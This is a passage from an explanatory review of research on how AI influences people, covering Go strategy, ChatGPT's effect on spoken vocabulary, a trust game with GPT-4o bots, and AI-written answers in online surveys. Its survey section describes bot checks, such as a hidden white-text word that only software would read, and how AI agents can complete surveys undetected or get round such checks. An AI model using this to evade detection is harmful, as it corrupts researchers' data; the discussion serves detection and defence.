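Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in how they opened the game. This is compatible with the finding that players improved, because they can play better later in a game without changing how they begin it. But Go players still train with AI, so their improvement does not show that their new skills would last without the machines,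 as the strategy did in nine of the experimental groups.

Go also shows how much harder it can be to recognise a better strategy in real life. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a popular move with a respectable record of wins, and professionals soon stopped playing it. They may have been right to trust him, but they were relying on his reputation, whereas the participants in the experiment could compare average scores.

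Beheim also discusses a different view, from Farrell and colleagues, that AI is a social technology that lets people use what others have already learned, like a very sophisticated encyclopedia. This probably fits the 2016 version of AlphaGo, which trained on human games, but it fits later Go programs less well because they trained without human games. On this view, an LLM that explains a known technique helps transmit it but has not discovered anything. The 2026 experiment is evidence about machines that make discoveries, so its results do not necessarily apply to everything people learn from chatbots.

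Speech is a useful comparison because people can adopt a chatbot's words without gaining anything from them. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied unscripted conversation in 824,634 podcast episodes. They looked for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often and estimated how common each would have been without ChatGPT, based on words that had followed similar trends before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT came out. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, although the increase was statistically credible for only 13.

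In an experiment by the same team, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of other tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time.

The three conditions may help to explain how people come to keep a machine's problem-solving strategy, but machines can evidently influence other parts of culture, such as word choice, without meeting them. "Mug", for example, is no better than "cup", and nobody needs a machine to discover it. The influence on word choice may not last. By the end of the podcast data, "delve" had fallen below its expected level in science and technology podcasts, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common. The fall in "delve" began around the time that OpenAI released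 a newer model for free and people were learning to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, so some speakers may have started to avoid it.

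## What changes when AI takes part in human exchanges and surveys?

People risked little by copying the machines in the strategy experiment, which only gave demonstrations. They risk more when they hand money to a stranger who has promised to return some of it. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested whom people choose for such a deal when some of the strangers are bots. Nussberger was one of the six authors. The three experiments had 975 participants from Prolific, and the bots ran on GPT-4o, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2024. The team reported on the same project in an earlier 2025 paper for the Cognitive Science Society.

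### Trusting a stranger with ten points

Each round of the game has one selector and two candidates:

1. The selector gets 10 points and sends both candidates the same question, such as how many points they would return.
2. Each candidate writes a reply, and all three players see both replies.
3. The selector invests the 10 points in one of the candidates or keeps them.
4. Invested points triple, so the chosen candidate receives 30 and returns anything from 0 to 30. The other candidate gets nothing.

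Candidates decided how much to return before they knew whether the selector had chosen them. Selectors also guessed how much each candidate would return, so the researchers could compare these guesses with the candidates' actual decisions.

Participants played in groups of five selectors and ten candidates. In mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots. Because everyone was anonymous and met in new combinations each round, selectors could learn only which kind of candidate tended to be reliable, not whether a particular candidate was.

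In Study 1, nobody told the selectors which candidates were bots. Bots returned 19.1 points on average, 9.1 more than the selector would have had by keeping the money. Human candidates returned 11.38, a gain of only 1.38. Bots also kept their promises, while people often returned less than they had promised.

Yet selectors chose a bot in 41% of rounds and a human in 45%, a difference that was not significant. In the rest, they kept their points. They could have told the two apart by length, because the bots' messages averaged 120 characters and the humans' 48. A selector who always picked the longer reply would have chosen a bot in 95% of the rounds that offered one.

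The selectors' guesses help to explain this. They expected about 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from humans, which underestimated bots by 5.4 points and overestimated humans by 1.4. Jiang and colleagues fitted a learning model to these guesses. The results suggested that selectors also lowered their expectations of bots after a poor return from a person, and also raised their expectations of people after a good return from a bot. Human candidates therefore benefited from the bots' high returns, and bots were chosen less often because humans had broken promises.

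### What happened when the bots had labels

In Study 2, the researchers told all participants that some candidates might be bots. In half of the groups, an icon also showed which ones were. At first, selectors who saw the icon favored humans, choosing them 53% of the time and bots 36% in the first two rounds, although they did not expect bots to return less. They seem to have preferred dealing with a person for reasons other than money.

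In the second half of the game, selectors chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. The icon let them attribute good returns to bots and bad returns to humans, so their expectations of the two diverged. The 54% figure understates their preference for bots. With random matching, both candidates are human in two of every nine rounds, so even a selector who always wanted a bot could have chosen one only 78% of the time.

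The human candidates returned less instead of competing by becoming more generous. This kept their earnings steady even though selectors chose them less often. A generous candidate would have paid the full cost of improving humans' reputation, while the other human candidates shared the benefit.

Study 3 extended the game from 10 rounds to 18. The labels had the same effects as before, but the human candidates' earnings fell in the second half. In the groups without labels, selectors also came to choose bots more often than humans, by 50% to 41% in the second half. But selectors in these groups who moved away from humans mostly kept their points instead of investing in bots. Those with the least accurate expectations kept their points most often. Repeating the result matters because each condition had only 15 groups, and the main comparisons in Study 2 were only just significant (p = .038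 and .045).

The biggest limit is that the bots did not learn during the game and were always generous. Labeling a candidate as a bot is useful when all bots behave alike, as these did. If some companies built honest bots and others built bots that promised 20 points and returned none, the label would help selectors much less. They would need to know which bot they were dealing with, but the game did not let anyone build an individual reputation.

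Jiang and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o was unusual by giving the same neutral instructions to five other LLMs. All five wrote longer messages than people did, and all but a small model from Mistral returned more points. The results are therefore less likely to depend on one model, but no participants played against the other five. Because the instructions were neutral, the check also cannot show what a bot would do if its owner told it to make money. The team calls the study a proof of concept.

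### People expect others to use AI more than they would

After Study 1, 55% of the participants in the all-human groups believed that at least one player was a bot. In *People have different expectations for their own versus others' use*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2024) report that people also seem ready to believe that others are using AI to communicate. Zoe Purcell led the research, and Nussberger contributed to its design and analysis. The study covered tools that alter messages between people, such as software that rewrites an email, changes a voice or adjusts a facial expression on a video call.

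In August 2021, 477 people in the UK looked at six examples of these tools. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating was 2.80 for their own likelihood of using the tools and 3.73 for other people's. A year later, 765 people in the US each rated either their own use or other people's on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages were 40 for themselves and 71 for others. Converting the published t-value gives an effect size (d) of about 1.3, a very large difference. Both samples were representative of their countries.

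The Americans also rated how acceptable it was to use the tools. They were slightly more accepting of other people's use (58) than of their own (53; d of about 0.2). When someone rated a tool 10 points more acceptable, they rated themselves about 8 points more likely to use it, but others only about 3 points more likely.

Secrecy mattered less than one might expect. British participants, who rated open and secret use side by side, found open use clearly more acceptable (3.41 against 2.72 out of 5). American participants each saw only one kind, and the difference was smaller, at about 3 points out of 100, and not significant. Scarcity showed a similar pattern in the interpretability studies.

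*Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the article, concluded that people overestimate how much others use these tools and expect that use to be irresponsible. The published article is rightly more cautious, because the team did not measure anyone's actual use. Participants may have overestimated other people's use, or they may have understated their own to look good. The question was also ambiguous, because someone asked how likely "others" are to use a tool might say "very likely" on the grounds that somebody surely will.

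People who expect others to use AI also don't necessarily notice when they do. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports a later study in which people judged a sender harshly if they knew that AI wrote the message. If nobody told them, they assumed that a person wrote it and formed a good impression. This partly answers Nussberger's question about whether recipients care who wrote an apology, since they seem to care when they know that AI wrote a message but rarely wonder whether it did.

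### When participants let an LLM answer

Researchers who run online studies can also mistake an LLM's answer for a person's. In the Nature Communications commentary *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), including Nussberger as last author, divide the problem into three forms.

In partial mediation, a participant uses an LLM for part of the work. Someone whose English is weak might ask ChatGPT to translate the instructions and polish an answer. The opinion may still be the participant's own, but LLMs tend to write alike and to reflect the views of rich Western countries. If many participants use LLMs this way, their answers look more similar than the people are.

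In full delegation, a participant starts an AI agent that completes the whole study. The agent operates a web browser, reads the consent form, answers the questions and submits the answers. One person could run agents in many studies at once. Agents may also respond to an experiment's conditions differently from people, so they can create an effect that does not exist in humans or hide one that does.

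Spillover is a change in people's behavior caused by their beliefs about LLMs or experience with them, even if nobody in the study uses one. For example, a player in a trust game might invest less because she suspects her partner is a bot. Spillover can also come from earlier experience, as when people pick up words from chatbots, or from changing norms, as when participants start to think using an LLM is acceptable because everyone does it.

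The three forms can make each other worse. If participants believe that others are letting an LLM do the work, they may feel freer to do so themselves, which makes the belief more accurate. Attempts to stop delegation can also increase spillover, because bot checks remind honest participants that bots may be taking part. Rilla and colleagues give reasons to expect these effects but do not measure them, and they say researchers still need ways to measure spillover.

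Pollution is especially problematic for research that compares people with machines. If some human candidates in the partner selection game had used an LLM to write their replies, the experiment would have understated the difference between humans and bots. Their messages were short, which suggests that few of them did.

### How common is it?

In a pilot study on Prolific, Nussberger's team recorded whether participants tried to copy or paste anything on a page with an open-ended question, and 45% did. This figure drew the most attention. Nussberger told New Scientist that the rates were "really shocking" and that, judging by data from the beginning of that year, "a substantial proportion of studies is contaminated".

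But copying and pasting does not prove that someone used AI. A participant might copy a question into a translation tool, or paste an answer they had drafted in another window. Some answers clearly did come from an LLM, including one with the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", but the team did not report how many. The main text of an earlier version, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025), described "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions". The published article says only that the copying and pasting suggests potential cases of AI use, which fits the evidence better.

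For the main study, which had about 1,000 participants, the team blocked copying and pasting and added other checks. The earlier version gives the results:

| What the team counted | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Pilot: tried to copy or paste | 45% |
| Main study: tried to copy or paste, although it was blocked | 4.7% |
| Main study: had a low score on an automatic check for bot-like behaviour | 2.7% |
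| Main study: wrote "hazelnut", a word hidden in white text that only software would normally read | 1.6% |
| Main study: did not get past a tick-box test for bots | 0.2% |

The hidden word is the best evidence of AI use in the table, since a person has no reason to mention hazelnuts. But only 2 of the 16 people it flagged also had a low score on the automatic check, so the checks evidently miss many cases that other checks detect. Several participants who passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers. The fall from 45% to 4.7% is also hard to interpret, because the safeguards may have discouraged LLM use, or some people may have switched to a method the checks could not detect, such as photographing the question with a phone.

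Other estimates of partial mediation are fairly high. Rilla and colleagues cite an experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues in which up to 24% of online workers used an LLM for a task even though the researchers had asked them not to. According to Stanford's Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users admitted to using LLMs in some of their survey work. Someone who had used an LLM only once would count, so this does not mean that LLMs wrote a third of all answers.

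Full delegation seems to be much rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, of around 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of them, but it flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the study, thinks even these came mostly from older scripted bots, because the answers were poor and modern chatbots did better than people on nearly all of the study's measures.

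In a test, the tool caught all 125 surveys that AI had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. But a tool that wrongly flags 1% or 2% of people could still flag none in a group that small, so the few responses it flagged at the 12 companies might all be false alarms. AI had completed its surveys in the test from start to finish, so the test did not measure how well the tool catches a person who pastes in a single AI-written answer. The participants also had high approval ratings from earlier studies, so the result may not apply to less experienced or less reliable ones.

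Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, declined an invitation to work on the study. He pointed out that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and said that outsiders cannot verify the result without access to the tool. Westwood had shown in 2025 that AI can complete online surveys undetected, which Nussberger told a reporter was "very alarming". She thought very few participants would have the skill or inclination to use such bots, but that those few could produce a large number of responses.

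Natalia Pinzón, who studies the quality of survey data at the University of California, Davis, called the Prolific study rigorous. She and Gordon both see bad data from humans as a bigger problem than AI agents, although Pinzón counts people who use LLMs to give fraudulent answers as part of the human problem. Their view is compatible with most of what Nussberger's team found, since a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer is still a human giving bad data.

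### What researchers and platforms can do

Rilla and colleagues do not expect anyone to eliminate LLM answers. They want to make cheating more trouble than it is worth, and recommend that researchers combine several measures because each has a way round it:

- Researchers can ask participants to confirm that their answers will be their own. This may discourage casual use, but it also reminds people that others might be cheating.
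- They can give instructions as pictures or videos, which are harder to paste into a chatbot, although many LLMs can now read screenshots.
- They can hide text in the page that only software would notice, until the agents learn to ignore it.
- They can ask for spoken answers or supervise participants on a video call. Live supervision gives the most certainty, but it takes a lot of staff time and raises privacy concerns.

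Researchers can also record how people type. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* applied this method to three studies with 928 Prolific participants in 2025. Prolific advises researchers against adding their own typing-speed checks, which can wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. Honest participants who keep failing checks may stop making an effort or leave.

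Rilla and colleagues ask the platforms to forbid unauthorised LLM use in their terms of service, explain the rules more clearly, and give researchers refunds and a way to report abuse. According to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*, Mechanical Turk already forbids participants to let AI do their tasks, and Prolific does too unless the study allows it. The guide cites a study in which answers on Prolific were about as good as those from a laboratory, while most of those on Mechanical Turk showed signs of AI help. A researcher's choice of platform may therefore matter as much as any safeguard in the survey itself.

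Rilla and colleagues ask the research community for shared code, common standards and, where a study needs close control, more use of physical laboratories, which they suggest universities share to keep the cost down. They do not propose going back to in-person interviews alone, which Gordon told Retraction Watch would be "extremely regressive" because the participants are usually less diverse.

They also doubt that LLM use will always count as pollution. If people routinely write with an LLM, a study that forbids it may show how they write alone but not how they write in everyday life. A researcher studying how well people apologise unaided needs to exclude LLMs, but one studying the apologies people actually send may need to allow them and record when participants use them.
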